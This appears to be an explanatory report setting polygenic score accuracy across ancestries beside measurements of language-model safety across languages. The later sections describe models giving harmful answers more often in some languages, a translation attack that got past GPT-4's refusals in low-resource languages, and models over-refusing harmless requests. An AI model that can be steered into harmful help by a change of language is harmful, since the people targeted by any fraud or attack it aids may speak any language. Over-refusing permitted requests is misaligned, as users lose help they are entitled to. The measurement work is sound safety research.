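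Genetic distance affects the scores themselves as well as their accuracy. In UK Biobank, scores rose or fell with distance for 82 of the 84 traits, and for 30 of those the score moved in the opposite direction from the trait. For example, more distant people had slightly more years of education but lower polygenic scores for education.

Ding and colleagues could partly explain one such reversal in ATLAS. Patients far from the training sample had lower counts of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, but higher scores for them. The Duffy-null variant strongly affects neutrophil counts in people of African ancestry, but the researchers had excluded it from the training data because it is so rare in white British people. Anyone who compared the average scores of two ancestry groups would have been wrong about which group had the higher neutrophil count. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that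 their calculated accuracies are too high for neutrophil counts in African Americans.

### Differences within Africa

Of the ancestry labels, "African ancestry" covers the widest variation in polygenic score accuracy. *Low and differential polygenic score generalizability among African populations* (2023) used simulations and data from South Africa, Uganda and the United Kingdom, and found that accuracy differs as much between African ancestries from different regions as it does between continental groups outside Africa. These ancestry differences also affected accuracy more than the other large differences between participants in Uganda and the United Kingdom.

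*KidneyGenAfrica multi-cohort Genome-wide association study and polygenic prediction of kidney function* (Kamiza, Chikowore and colleagues, 2026) examines how fast the kidneys filter blood in about 26,000 people across eastern, western and southern Africa and 81,000 people of African ancestry living elsewhere. In the regional analyses, four variants passed the significance cut-off, but none replicated in the other African regions. Three of the four don't vary in the European and East Asian reference samples.

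The researchers then compared seven scores on 3,180 people in Malawi. These are four of them:

| Source of the weights | People in the study | R squared in Malawi |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Africa, without the Malawi cohort | 4,527 | 0.11% |
| All African-ancestry data | 109,416 | 0.022% |
| All ancestries combined | 1,046,070 | 0.007% |
| Eastern Africa | About 10,500 | 0.0003% |

The southern African score was the most accurate, although the largest study had about 230 times as many participants. The southern African participants were genetically closest to the Malawians, which fits the other evidence that accuracy falls with genetic distance.

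The result is fragile, though. A score that explains 0.11% of the variation is useless to a patient, and its p-value was 0.037. If all seven scores had no predictive value and were independent of one another, the best of them would still have nearly a one in four chance of reaching that p-value. Kamiza and colleagues describe the nearby scores as significantly better than the distant ones, but these results are too weak to support that claim. The clearer finding is that a score built from a million mostly distant participants had no detectable accuracy in Malawi.

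### Predicting the error for one person

In *Three open questions in polygenic score portability* (January 2026), Joyce Wang, Arbel Harpak and colleagues tested whether a doctor could use a patient's genetic distance from the training sample to estimate how far off the patient's score is likely to be. They trained scores for 15 traits on 336,923 white British participants in UK Biobank and tested them on 69,500 other participants. On their scale, the average person in the training sample has a distance of 1, Han Chinese people from Beijing average about 102, and Yoruba people from Ibadan in Nigeria average about 193.

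Wang, Harpak and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways. For groups, they sorted people by distance into 250 bins of 278 people and calculated how much of the trait's variation the score explained in each bin. For individuals, they squared the difference between the predicted and actual trait values. Group accuracy for height fell steadily with distance, much as in the earlier studies, but distance explained only 0.51% of the variation in individual squared errors for height.

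The Townsend deprivation index, a measure of how poor a neighbourhood is, explained between 0.02% and 0.53% of the variation in error, depending on the trait. For most traits it explained more than genetic distance did. Errors were larger in poorer areas for 11 of the 15 traits, and the other four were all white blood cell traits.

The correlation of −0.95 and the explained share of 0.5% are compatible because they describe different things. Ding and colleagues calculated the accuracy that a person at a given distance should expect. Wang, Harpak and colleagues measured the error that each person actually got, and an earlier version of *Three open questions in polygenic score portability* calls accuracy at that level "extremely noisy". Someone whose height is hard to predict may still get a nearly perfect prediction by luck.

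A made-up case shows how much luck matters. A trait has a variance of 1, and a score explains 20% of the variation in half the population and none in the other half. We know from genetic distance exactly which half each person is in. The average squared error is 0.8 in the first half and 1.0 in the second.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the variance of the squared errors is twice the square of their average. This variance is 1.28 in the first half and 2 in the second, or 1.64 on average. The difference between the two halves' average squared errors adds only 0.01. Distance therefore explains 0.01/1.65, or about 0.6%, of the variation in squared error, even though it determines whether the score works.

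An explained share of 0.5% is therefore compatible with a steep decline in accuracy between groups. It is a good reason not to use distance to tell patients how wrong their scores are, but not to stop reporting accuracy by distance. The result for deprivation is harder to dismiss, because the same chance variation affects both measures and deprivation still explained more than distance for most traits. However, Wang, Harpak and colleagues fitted each measure separately. Ancestry and poverty are related in Britain, so some of what deprivation explains may be due to ancestry, and vice versa.

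### Age, sex and social position

One way to separate social circumstances from ancestry is to hold ancestry nearly constant. Mostafavi, Harpak and colleagues (2020) did this in *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group*, using 337,536 unrelated white British participants in UK Biobank. Differences in linkage disequilibrium and allele frequencies, which cause most of the accuracy loss in people of African ancestry, are small within this group, so they can't affect accuracy much.

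Accuracy still varied a lot. With equal numbers of men and women in the training sample, a score for diastolic blood pressure was 1.15 times as accurate in women as in men. A score for body mass index was 1.4 times as accurate in the youngest quarter of participants as in the oldest. A score for years of schooling was twice as accurate in the quarter with the lowest social position as in the quarter with the highest. That difference is as large as the average gap between Europeans and East Asians in the comparison by Martin and colleagues.

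Accuracy also depended on the make-up of the training sample. When Mostafavi and colleagues trained the blood pressure score only on women, its advantage in women grew, to 1.35 times its accuracy in men. Training it only on men made it about equally accurate in both sexes, but somewhat less accurate overall.

Mostafavi and colleagues found that heritability was the same or higher in the groups where the trait varied more. This suggests that the differences in accuracy don't come from some groups having more varied environments, which would lower heritability by leaving genes with a smaller share of the total variation. The same variants seemed to matter in every group, with genetic correlations close to 1, but their effects were larger in the groups where the score worked better. For example, each weight-raising allele may add more weight in younger people than in older ones.

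The schooling result needs some caution because education affects a person's later social position, so sorting adults by social position also sorts them by education and narrows the range of schooling within each group. Mostafavi and colleagues picked these three traits because earlier work had suggested they would vary, so the study can't show how common such differences are.

The researchers then compared ordinary association studies with studies of siblings to see what the weights contain. Siblings have the same parents and inherit their parents' alleles at random, so comparing them largely leaves out the effects of the parents' own genes on the home. The researchers chose the sample sizes so that the two sets of weights would be equally precise. For most of 20 traits, including blood pressure and hair colour, both kinds of score did about equally well. For height, schooling, household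 income and smoking, the sibling-based scores were clearly worse.

The ordinary weights for those traits must therefore capture more than the direct effects of a person's DNA. For schooling, they probably also capture the influence of parents, whose genes affect how they raise their children. For height, they may also reflect tall people's tendency to have children with other tall people. Both effects help prediction in the population where they occur, but may be weaker elsewhere. Alemu and colleagues tested whether family-based weights predict better across ancestries and found modest improvements for a few traits, such as body mass index in people of African ancestry.

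### Traits that don't follow the trend

Height is the standard example in this field, but its scores lose accuracy in an unusually regular way as genetic distance from the training sample increases. In the data from Wang, Harpak and colleagues, individual-level accuracy for weight and body fat was highest at intermediate distances. For white blood cell traits, group-level accuracy dropped almost to zero a short distance from the training sample.

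To find out why, the researchers re-estimated the effects of the scores' variants in people outside the training sample. Their main example was the count of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. Among the 38,992 test participants genetically closest to the training sample, the estimated effects of 31.7% of the variants in the lymphocyte score changed sign, so that, for example, an allele that had seemed to raise the count now seemed to lower it.

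Some variants will change sign by chance because estimates from the smaller sample are less precise. If none of the variants had any real effect, about half would change sign. Triglycerides, a type of blood fat, are a fairer baseline because their heritability is similar, and only 9.6% of the variants in that score changed sign.

Wang, Harpak and colleagues hypothesize that natural selection explains this result. Populations have faced different infections at different times, which could make the variants that affect immunity change faster than those for other traits. The researchers had excluded the major histocompatibility complex, a region of chromosome 6 with many immune genes, so the result comes from the rest of the genome.

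The lymphocyte variants with the largest weights also become more variable with distance. This makes the problem worse, because the scores spread out more widely as the weights stop being correct. For most traits, the scores instead bunch together in distant groups because the variants they use are less variable there.

For some traits, accuracy varies less with ancestry. *Cross‐Ancestry Polygenic Prediction* (2026) found a large gap between European and South Asian accuracy for height, but almost none for HDL cholesterol, which depends on fewer variants. Ding and colleagues found a similar pattern for lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood. It depends on the fewest variants of the 84 traits they studied, and its accuracy had the weakest correlation with distance, at −0.71.

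Like the formula for relative accuracy, genetic distance predicts a score's accuracy poorly when a few variants account for most of the score's predictive power. Wang, Harpak and colleagues propose measuring ancestry only in the parts of the genome that a score uses.

### How the metric changes the trend

Two reasonable measures of accuracy can also conflict on whether a score gets better or worse with genetic distance from the training sample. Wang, Harpak and colleagues found that scores for triglycerides, lymphocyte count and total white blood cell count explained almost none of the variation in the most distant groups, but the prediction errors for individuals were smaller there than near the training sample.

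Prediction errors can be smaller in a distant group, even when the score has no predictive value there, if the trait varies less in that group. For example, if a trait has a variance of 10 near the training sample and the errors have a variance of 8, R squared is 0.2. If the trait has a variance of only 6 in a distant group and the score explains none of it, the errors also have a variance of 6, and R squared is 0.

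R squared can also mislead in the opposite direction. In *Risk factors affecting polygenic score performance across diverse cohorts*, Hui, Dudek and colleagues (2025) studied a score for body mass index in UK Biobank participants of European ancestry. R squared was higher in the youngest fifth than in the oldest, even though the average squared error was also higher. In younger people, a given increase in the score goes with a larger increase in body mass index, which raises the explained variation and can outweigh the larger errors.

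Depending on the metric, a polygenic score can also look more or less accurate for poorer people. Hui and colleagues found that the score's effect on body mass index grows by about 7% for each standard deviation of deprivation, which tends to raise R squared in poorer areas. Wang, Harpak and colleagues found larger errors for the same trait in poorer areas.

For diseases, the usual measures are precision, the share of people flagged as high-risk who have the disease, and recall, the share of people with the disease whom the score flags. Wang, Harpak and colleagues calculated both for asthma and type 2 diabetes, with more than 5,000 cases of each in the test sample. For diabetes, they flagged everyone whose score would be in the top quarter of the training sample. For asthma, the two measures moved together as genetic distance from the training sample increased. For diabetes, precision stayed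 roughly constant at medium and large distances while recall rose, so the score seemed to improve in the people least like its training sample.

The study doesn't settle why, but a score can produce this pattern without being any use. The numbers below are invented:

| | Near the training sample | Far from it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with diabetes | 50 | 80 |
| People flagged | 250 | 600 |
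| Flagged people with diabetes | 20 | 48 |
| Precision | 8% | 8% |
| Recall | 40% | 60% |

In the near group, 5% of people have diabetes, so a precision of 8% is better than chance. In the far group, 8% have it, so flagging 600 people at random would do just as well. Recall went up only because the fixed cut-off flagged more people. Similarly, over-refusal can lower a chatbot's harmful compliance rate even if the chatbot is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

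Which measure to use depends on what happens to the people the score flags. Wang, Harpak and colleagues suggest prioritizing recall when a safe treatment is widely available, because missing a case is then worse than a false positive. When the treatment is risky, precision matters more.

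## Measured safety of language models across languages

In 2023, researchers released MultiJail and XSafety, two sets of harmful requests, each in ten languages, and found that models refused less reliably outside English. M-ALERT, released in 2024, contains about 75,000 prompts in five European languages.

Measurements from 2026 are more mixed. Some models are less safe outside English, others are least safe in English, and the same model can move from one group to the other when researchers change the test.

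### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

The rate at which a model complies with harmful requests doesn't show why it complies. A model may answer a harmful request in Swahili because its safety training is weak in every language, because it handles Swahili badly, or because the request was mistranslated. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, Stanford University, May 2026) uses a method from exam statistics to try to separate these causes.

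The researchers sent MultiJail's 315 requests to 61 model configurations from five families that they class as closed (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek). The requests were in English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The 61 configurations cover only 16 models, most of them run at four levels of randomness. Most of the 16 are the smaller, cheaper models in their families.

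Each configuration answered each prompt ten times, producing 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded them from 1 (fully harmful) to 5 (a clear refusal), and the researchers counted 4 and 5 as safe. Two human evaluators agreed with GPT-5.2's safe-or-unsafe classification on 93% and 97% of a sample of 300.

The exam method is called item response theory. Examiners use it to compare pupils who sat papers of different difficulty, by estimating each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here the pupils are models, the questions are harmful requests, and a safe response is a correct answer:

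P(safe) = σ(αᵢ × [(θⱼ + δⱼₗ) − (βᵢ + γₗ + τᵢₗ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The indices i, j and l stand for the prompt, the model configuration and the language.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | How robust the model's safety is overall |
| δ | How much more or less robust it is in this language than in English |
| β | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
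| γ | How much harder prompts in this language are in general |
| τ | How much harder this particular prompt is in this language, beyond γ |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

Suppose α is 1, a model has a θ of 0.9 and a prompt has a β of −1.1. In English the difference is 2.0, so the model responds safely 88% of the time. In Swahili, with a δ of −0.2 and a γ of 0.3, the difference falls to 1.5 and the model responds safely 82% of the time. If this prompt also has a τ of 2.5 in Swahili, the difference is −1.0 and the model responds safely 27% of the time.

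The data alone can't separate γ from τ. If every request were harder in Swahili, the cause could be the language as a whole (γ) or a separate gap for each prompt (τ). Zhang and colleagues therefore set δ, γ and τ to zero in English and held τ close to zero for 40 anchor prompts whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages. For the other prompts, they assumed that most gaps were small unless there was strong evidence otherwise.

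The choice of anchors is the weak point. When the researchers simulated data in which half the prompts had realistic gaps, about 27% of the anchors their procedure picked also had gaps. Estimates for single prompts also change when another language replaces English as the reference, though the ranking of the models changes little.

The fitted model predicts responses well even in a language left out of the fitting, with an AUC of 0.875. When a whole family of models was left out, the AUC was 0.834, and averaging the other families' results for the same prompt and language did better, at 0.863. Knowing who made a model seems to matter more for these predictions than having data on the language.

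Safety was also mostly one trait. Models that refused one kind of harmful request tended to refuse the others, and the main factor behind the responses was 7.4 times as strong as the second. On XSafety, which the team used as a check, the ratio was only 3.3, barely above the team's minimum of 3 for treating safety as a single trait.

### When English is the least safe language

The harmful compliance rate was highest in English for 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. GPT models more often had their highest rate in Swahili or Javanese, as the older benchmarks would suggest.

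Grok's harmful compliance rate was much higher in English (22.0%) than in Javanese (15.4%), Swahili (14.7%) or Bengali (12.3%). In the versions that don't reason before answering, the rate was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali.

Polygenic scores rarely show this pattern. If refusal generalized like a polygenic score for height, a model trained mostly on English would be safest in English and less safe in languages more distant from English.

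One possible explanation is that the models didn't understand the low-resource languages and so produced nothing harmful. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini mark the Grok responses that showed a failure to understand the language. It marked about 2% of the responses in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali combined. Excluding these changed each language's rate by less than one percentage point, and English stayed at least six points above the other three.

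This rules out obvious incomprehension, but a model could still recognise a few alarming words in Bengali and refuse without understanding the rest, because the check counted every refusal of a harmful request as genuine. The researchers report this check only for the Grok family, the one in which they had seen possible signs of the problem, and for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-5.2 found that GPT-4.1-mini failed to understand the language in 0.32% of its Javanese responses and in none of its responses in the other languages.

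The study also has no separate set of harmless requests. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. The study counts a refusal of that question as safe. Grok may therefore be more careful with harmful requests in Bengali, or it may just refuse more requests of every kind.

The 22 configurations are not independent results, because settings of the same model behave alike. Counting each model once, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16 models. On XSafety, English was the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations, but eight Grok configurations had dropped out of this group and eight GPT configurations had joined it. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the reversal isn't specific to Grok or to one benchmark. It also means the reversal isn't a fixed property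 of a model. They have no explanation for it, though they suggest that developers may have aimed for different balances of helpfulness and safety.

The prompt-specific gaps look more like the familiar pattern. After adjusting for each language's overall difficulty, 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili than in English. In the other seven languages, the share was 17% to 27%. The largest gaps tended to involve physical crimes such as theft.

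Bad translation explains only about 1% of the variation in τ, but it produced some of the most extreme cases. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming a car. Native speakers found noticeable or worse problems in 11% of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts they rated, although the benchmark was supposed to have native-quality translations.

Models also responded less consistently in low-resource languages, where they were more likely to refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. Most studies collect a single response per prompt, so they measure safety less precisely in these languages.

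### Harmful compliance and over-refusal in 60 languages

The widest recent measurement covers open-weight models. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) published the MSafeTemp dataset in October with *How I Aligned Your Model*. They turned 200 harmful English requests into templates, translated these into 59 other languages, and filled them in with details that made each request either harmful or harmless. Most harmful prompts therefore have a harmless counterpart with nearly the same wording, which lets researchers measure both harmful compliance and over-refusal on matched text.

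| Model | Harmful compliance, English originals | Harmful compliance, translated | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 25.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

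Olmo's results are the clearest reason to test safety in languages other than English. It answered none of the 200 English originals but 13.7% of the translated requests. Its true failure rate in English is probably below 1.5%, so chance can't explain the difference. Llama, by contrast, was least safe in English.

The English originals are an imperfect baseline because the translated prompts also went through the template process, so the two differ in more than language. Rewording alone made no consistent difference on this set. On a second set, built from 500 other requests in 44 languages, rewording raised harmful compliance by up to 3.7 percentage points. Olmo's harmful compliance rose after translation on that set too, from 2.8% to 10.7%.

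Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS both stayed below 1% on both sets after translation. GPT-OSS did so partly by refusing many prompts, including 31.8% of the harmless counterparts in the first set and 45.1% in the second. Qwen3.5 refused 3.5% and 17.0% of them.

The over-refusal figures are probably too high. Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts who are native or fluent speakers to check a sample of the prompts in 11 languages. The experts agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, often because the harmless version still looked harmful. Refusing the disputed 35% would not be an error by the experts' standards, so disputed labels could account for all of GPT-OSS's 31.8% but not all of its 45.1%. Qwen3.5 refused far fewer of the same prompts.

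All these rates come from a single judge, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, which OpenAI built to classify content. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives multilingual results only for the model's use as a chatbot, and these don't directly measure how well it classifies text in other languages. The judge is also closely related to GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models it graded. Neuwinger and colleagues had two judges from another model family regrade 5,000 responses, and the main results kept the same direction. It remains uncertain whether the judge is equally strict in all 60 languages.

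They also made versions of the harmful requests that replaced generic details with local organisations, events and institutions. Harmful compliance fell for five of seven models on the first set and six of seven on the second. But with the wording held fixed, models failed on partly different requests in the local and generic versions, with only 40 to 45% overlap. A benchmark made only by translation would miss some of these failures, much as a genotyping chip designed around European variants misses variants found elsewhere.

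### What safety training costs in usefulness

Over-refusal rates count only outright refusals. A model can also answer a harmless question but leave out useful details because the subject looks dangerous. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, August 2026) tried to measure refusals and omissions together.

One study compared four open models with copies altered so that they no longer refuse. Each model and its copy answered harmless requests that look alarming, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful. The copy's win rate measures how much the original model's tendency to refuse reduces its helpfulness. A rate of 50% would mean the two versions were equally helpful.

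| Model | Safety cost in English | Average in the other five languages | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4% | 39.3% | +10.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training consistently has greater drawbacks for people who use other languages than for English speakers. Their results support this for two of the four models. Llama shows almost no difference, and with Qwen3 the drawbacks are greater for English speakers. The researchers attribute Qwen3's result to safety training that fails to take effect outside English.

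"Cost" is also a slightly misleading name for a win rate below 50%. The safety-trained Gemma was more helpful than the copy in every language, but by a smaller margin outside English. The judge preferred it in 82.5% of comparisons in English and about 63% in the other languages. Part of its lead may come from damage done to the copy, which scored 62.2 on general multilingual tests, compared with 66.0 for the original.

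To see how much of the gap comes from safety, the researchers repeated the comparison with ordinary requests that shouldn't trigger a refusal. Qwen2.5's gap fell to −0.1 points. Gemma's fell to 6.2, so about a third of its original gap seems unrelated to safety. They also checked whether the judge favored longer answers. Among pairs of similar length, the original gaps shrank to 13.3 points for Gemma and 8.0 for Qwen2.5.

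On the hardest set of harmless requests, Gemma refused 22 of 100 in English, 37 in Chinese, 46 in Arabic and 53 in Vietnamese. On the two easier sets, refusals differed little across languages, and most of the lost usefulness came from answers that were less detailed or covered less.

Yoon and colleagues also say that most non-English languages have both less protection from harmful answers and a higher safety cost, but their published rates show both problems in only 9 of the 20 combinations of model and language. Four of those nine involve Gemma, where the shortfall in protection is only one or two percentage points on a test of 315 prompts and could easily be due to chance.

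In one controlled experiment, researchers trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same 60,000 multilingual examples, then trained one on 20,000 English safety examples and the other on 20,000 more ordinary multilingual ones. The safety cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages. The English safety data changed the model's answers most in English, which is what we would expect if safety training transfers only partly across languages.

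In the study's MultiJail results, English was the safest language for Llama-3.3-70B, the model that was least safe in English in MSafeTemp. It answered 7.9% of harmful requests in English, 8.9% in Thai, 12.7% in Chinese and in Korean, 15.2% in Arabic and 16.2% in Vietnamese. The two studies used different prompts, judges and languages, any of which could explain the difference, so a claim that a model is "safer in English" should name the test.

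Thai is the only one of those five languages that Llama-3.3 officially supports. It had the lowest rate of the five even though it has the fewest resources, which fits the idea that deliberate coverage helps, but one language isn't enough to prove it.

### Indic and West African languages

Two smaller studies report some of the steepest declines, and both have trouble with their baselines.

In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on 280 harmful requests in English and five Indian languages. They compared their averages with figures for European languages from a 2025 study by Derner and Batistič, and concluded that safety collapses in the Indian languages.

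| Language | Source of the figures | Refused | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Derner and Batistič | 82.7% | 4.7% |
| French | Derner and Batistič | 83.0% | 4.0% |
| German | Derner and Batistič | 80.7% | 3.7% |
| Spanish | Derner and Batistič | 86.3% | 1.3% |
| English | Shukla and colleagues | 39.3% | 4.7% |
| Hindi | Shukla and colleagues | 43.8% | 6.1% |
| Marathi | Shukla and colleagues | 40.7% | 10.4% |
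| Assamese | Shukla and colleagues | 29.9% | 10.2% |
| Gujarati | Shukla and colleagues | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Kannada | Shukla and colleagues | 21.4% | 21.1% |

The rate was about 83% in French in one study and 44% in Hindi in the other, but the English rate was lower by just as much in the second study, so most of the difference must come from the models and prompts. Within the second study, the models refused slightly more often in Hindi and Marathi than in English. Comparing the French and Hindi rates directly is like comparing the accuracy of a height score in Germans with that of a blood pressure score in Indians. Relative accuracy is meaningful only when the same score is used in both groups.

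The harmful answers are better evidence because they can be compared within the new study. Their rate rose from 4.7% in English to 22.0% in Gujarati and 21.1% in Kannada. The two English rows have identical rates of harmful answers despite very different refusal rates, which could be a coincidence.

Many responses were neither refusals nor harmful answers. For example, a model sometimes answered a harmful request in Kannada with general remarks about the Kannada language. Shukla and colleagues report that the share of these unclassified responses was 56% in English, 56% in Gujarati and 50% in Hindi. They treat such responses as a further breakdown of safety in Indian languages and describe the English share as much smaller, although in their figures it is no smaller than the share in Gujarati or Hindi.

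Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, measured refusals in four West African languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers.

These numbers come from 14 prompts per language. If the model refused 5 of 14 requests in Igala, its true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 61%. The sample is large enough to suggest a gap with English but too small to rank the four languages. The method may also have inflated the gap, because a program identified refusals mainly by searching for English phrases such as "I cannot". A refusal written in Yoruba would usually count as compliance unless it was very short. The English prompts were also blunter than the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language.

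Faruna summarises the gap as one minus the ratio of the refusal rate in the new language to the rate in English, which corresponds to one minus relative accuracy for polygenic scores. This formula gives 0.61 for Igala, but the published value is 0.55, which is the English rate minus the Igala rate.

### What the developers publish

Independent studies mostly test open models and cheaper commercial ones. A reader looking for results on the most capable models would naturally start with the system card, a report on a model's testing that its developer publishes at release.

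Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports multilingual safety as a single figure for all languages combined, a change of less than 0.2% from the previous model, Gemini 3.0 Pro. Without the earlier model's rate, readers can't work out how often the new model gives harmful answers in any language. Safety could also have worsened in one language and improved in another with little effect on the combined figure.

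OpenAI described its GPT-5 test sets for disallowed content as covering multiple languages. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the main scores for disallowed content by category of harm, such as harassment or gore.

OpenAI also estimates how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break the company's rules in real use by having it respond to a sample of past ChatGPT conversations. For harassment, the estimate is 8.6 violations per 100,000 turns. An average like this weights each language by its share of traffic. If a language made up 0.1% of turns and had ten times the usual violation rate, the overall figure would rise by less than 1%.

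Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) includes a section on multilingual performance in its capability tests, covering two benchmarks, GMMLU and MILU. Anthropic notes in the card that the quality of Claude's output varies by language.

Google and OpenAI have since released newer models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated in October 2026, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several for the GPT-6 family.

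### Users can choose a language

Neuwinger and colleagues warn that low-resource languages open a route to misuse, because chatbot users can pick any language the model understands, and translation software lets them pick one they don't speak. Patients, by contrast, can't choose their ancestry, so a polygenic score that gives Yoruba patients worse predictions is no less accurate for anyone in Britain.

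A safety gap in one language can harm people who never use that language. Suppose a model answers 1% of harmful requests in 59 languages and 20% in the sixtieth. Its average rate is 1.3%, but for someone who can switch languages to get a harmful answer, the rate is 20%. The victims of a resulting fraud or attack may speak any language. The risk is smaller if the model's answers in its weakest language are too poor to be useful, but the harmful compliance rate doesn't measure usefulness well.

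The comparison with genetics is more accurate for people with harmless requests. A Vietnamese speaker who knows no English is stuck with the model's over-refusal rate in Vietnamese, though someone who speaks both languages can ask again in English.

Developers therefore need two summaries of the same measurements. The rates for each language, together with the number of people who use that language, show how well the model serves its users. The highest harmful compliance rate in any language is more relevant to deliberate misuse.

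That highest rate is hard to estimate. If a model's true rate were 5% in all 60 languages and researchers tested 200 prompts in each, chance alone would raise the highest measured rate to around 9%. Researchers would need to retest a language with new prompts before treating it as the weak point.

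## Whether linguistic distance or scarce data predicts the safety gap

Shukla and colleagues compared Indian and European languages to test whether safety declines with linguistic distance, and concluded that it does. Lemofouet and colleagues instead sort the evidence on the safety gap by how much text a language has. They cite a 2023 experiment in which translating harmful English prompts into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages.

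Linguistic distance and scarce data often predict the same safety gap, because many of the languages with the most text online are relatives of English. But if distance causes the gap, developers should spread their safety data across language families, whereas if scarcity causes it, even a close relative of English needs its own safety data when it has little text.

### What the two distances measure

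Geneticists measure genetic distance from the centre of the training sample. In the data from *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, this distance correlates above 0.98 with F_ST, a standard measure of how much two populations differ. F_ST compares the genetic variation within populations with the variation in all of them combined. If an allele has a frequency of 20% in one population and 80% in another, the variation is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 within each population and 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 in the two combined, so F_ST is 1 − 0.32/0.5 = 0.36. Geneticists also have a theoretical reason to use F_ST, because under simple assumptions about evolution and environment, it should fully predict how a score's accuracy varies with ancestry.

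Linguistic distance has no agreed definition. These are the common ones:

| Basis | How researchers calculate it |
|---|---|
| Grammar | The share of features, such as word order, on which two languages differ |
| Descent | How much of their path through the family tree two languages share |
| Geography | The distance between the places where people speak them |
| Sound | Differences in their speech sounds and sound patterns |
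| Vocabulary | Differences between lists of basic words |
| Script | Differences between their writing systems |
| Shared word pieces | How many short character sequences or word fragments two text samples have in common |

Only the last of these requires text from the datasets, and researchers usually take that text from the task they are studying, not from the model's pretraining data.

*Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve, 2025) compared measures of similarity between languages. Measures based on vocabulary and on descent correlated at 0.87. Two measures of grammatical similarity from different databases correlated at only 0.61, so the choice of database can change which languages count as close.

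Some of the measures also have flaws. Ng, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Modality Matching Matters*, point out that URIEL, a widely used database of language distances, places each language at a single point on the map, with English near London. URIEL also gives German's relationship to Hindi the same weight as its much closer relationship to English. Blaschke and colleagues avoided the ready-made distances in URIEL's accompanying software because, for some languages, it returned the maximum distance in every comparison.

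*MGhana-ST* (2026) found that Twi and Fante, two Ghanaian varieties of Akan, were the best pair for transfer in its speech translation tests. But URIEL's grammar measure ranks Twi closest to Ga, a separate language.

Geneticists measure a person's genetic distance from the sample used to train a polygenic score, so they recalculate it for each new sample. Linguistic distance from English doesn't depend on a model's training data, so Belarusian is equally far from English whether the model learned from a million pages of Belarusian or none.

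### How well distance predicts transfer

The least encouraging result for linguistic distance comes from *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (Harmsen, Garst and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers used published measurements of how much pretraining on one language helps a model with another, covering all 552 ordered pairs of 24 languages. They tried to predict transfer for languages they had left out when fitting their models.

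A set of six URIEL distances correlated with the measured transfer at only 0.095. The best ready-made measure, overlap in short character sequences, correlated at 0.225, accounting for about 5% of the variation.

A more flexible model, which used 387 structural features of the languages, reached a correlation of 0.705. This is weaker evidence for grammar than it appears, because some of the improvement probably has little to do with distance. The model received each language's own features as well as the differences between them, so it could learn that some languages are good sources for almost every other. When neither language in a pair appeared in the fitting data, the correlation fell to about 0.41. A comparison model that used only script, family, region and the size of each language's Wikipedia reached 0.62, and the researchers couldn't establish that the more flexible model's advantage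 over it was real.

English was the best source language on average, but after Harmsen and colleagues adjusted for Wikipedia size, script, descent and geography, Marathi and Filipino ranked highest. Although the exact order changed between reruns, English consistently lost its lead. Its apparent strength as a source may therefore come largely from the amount of English text.

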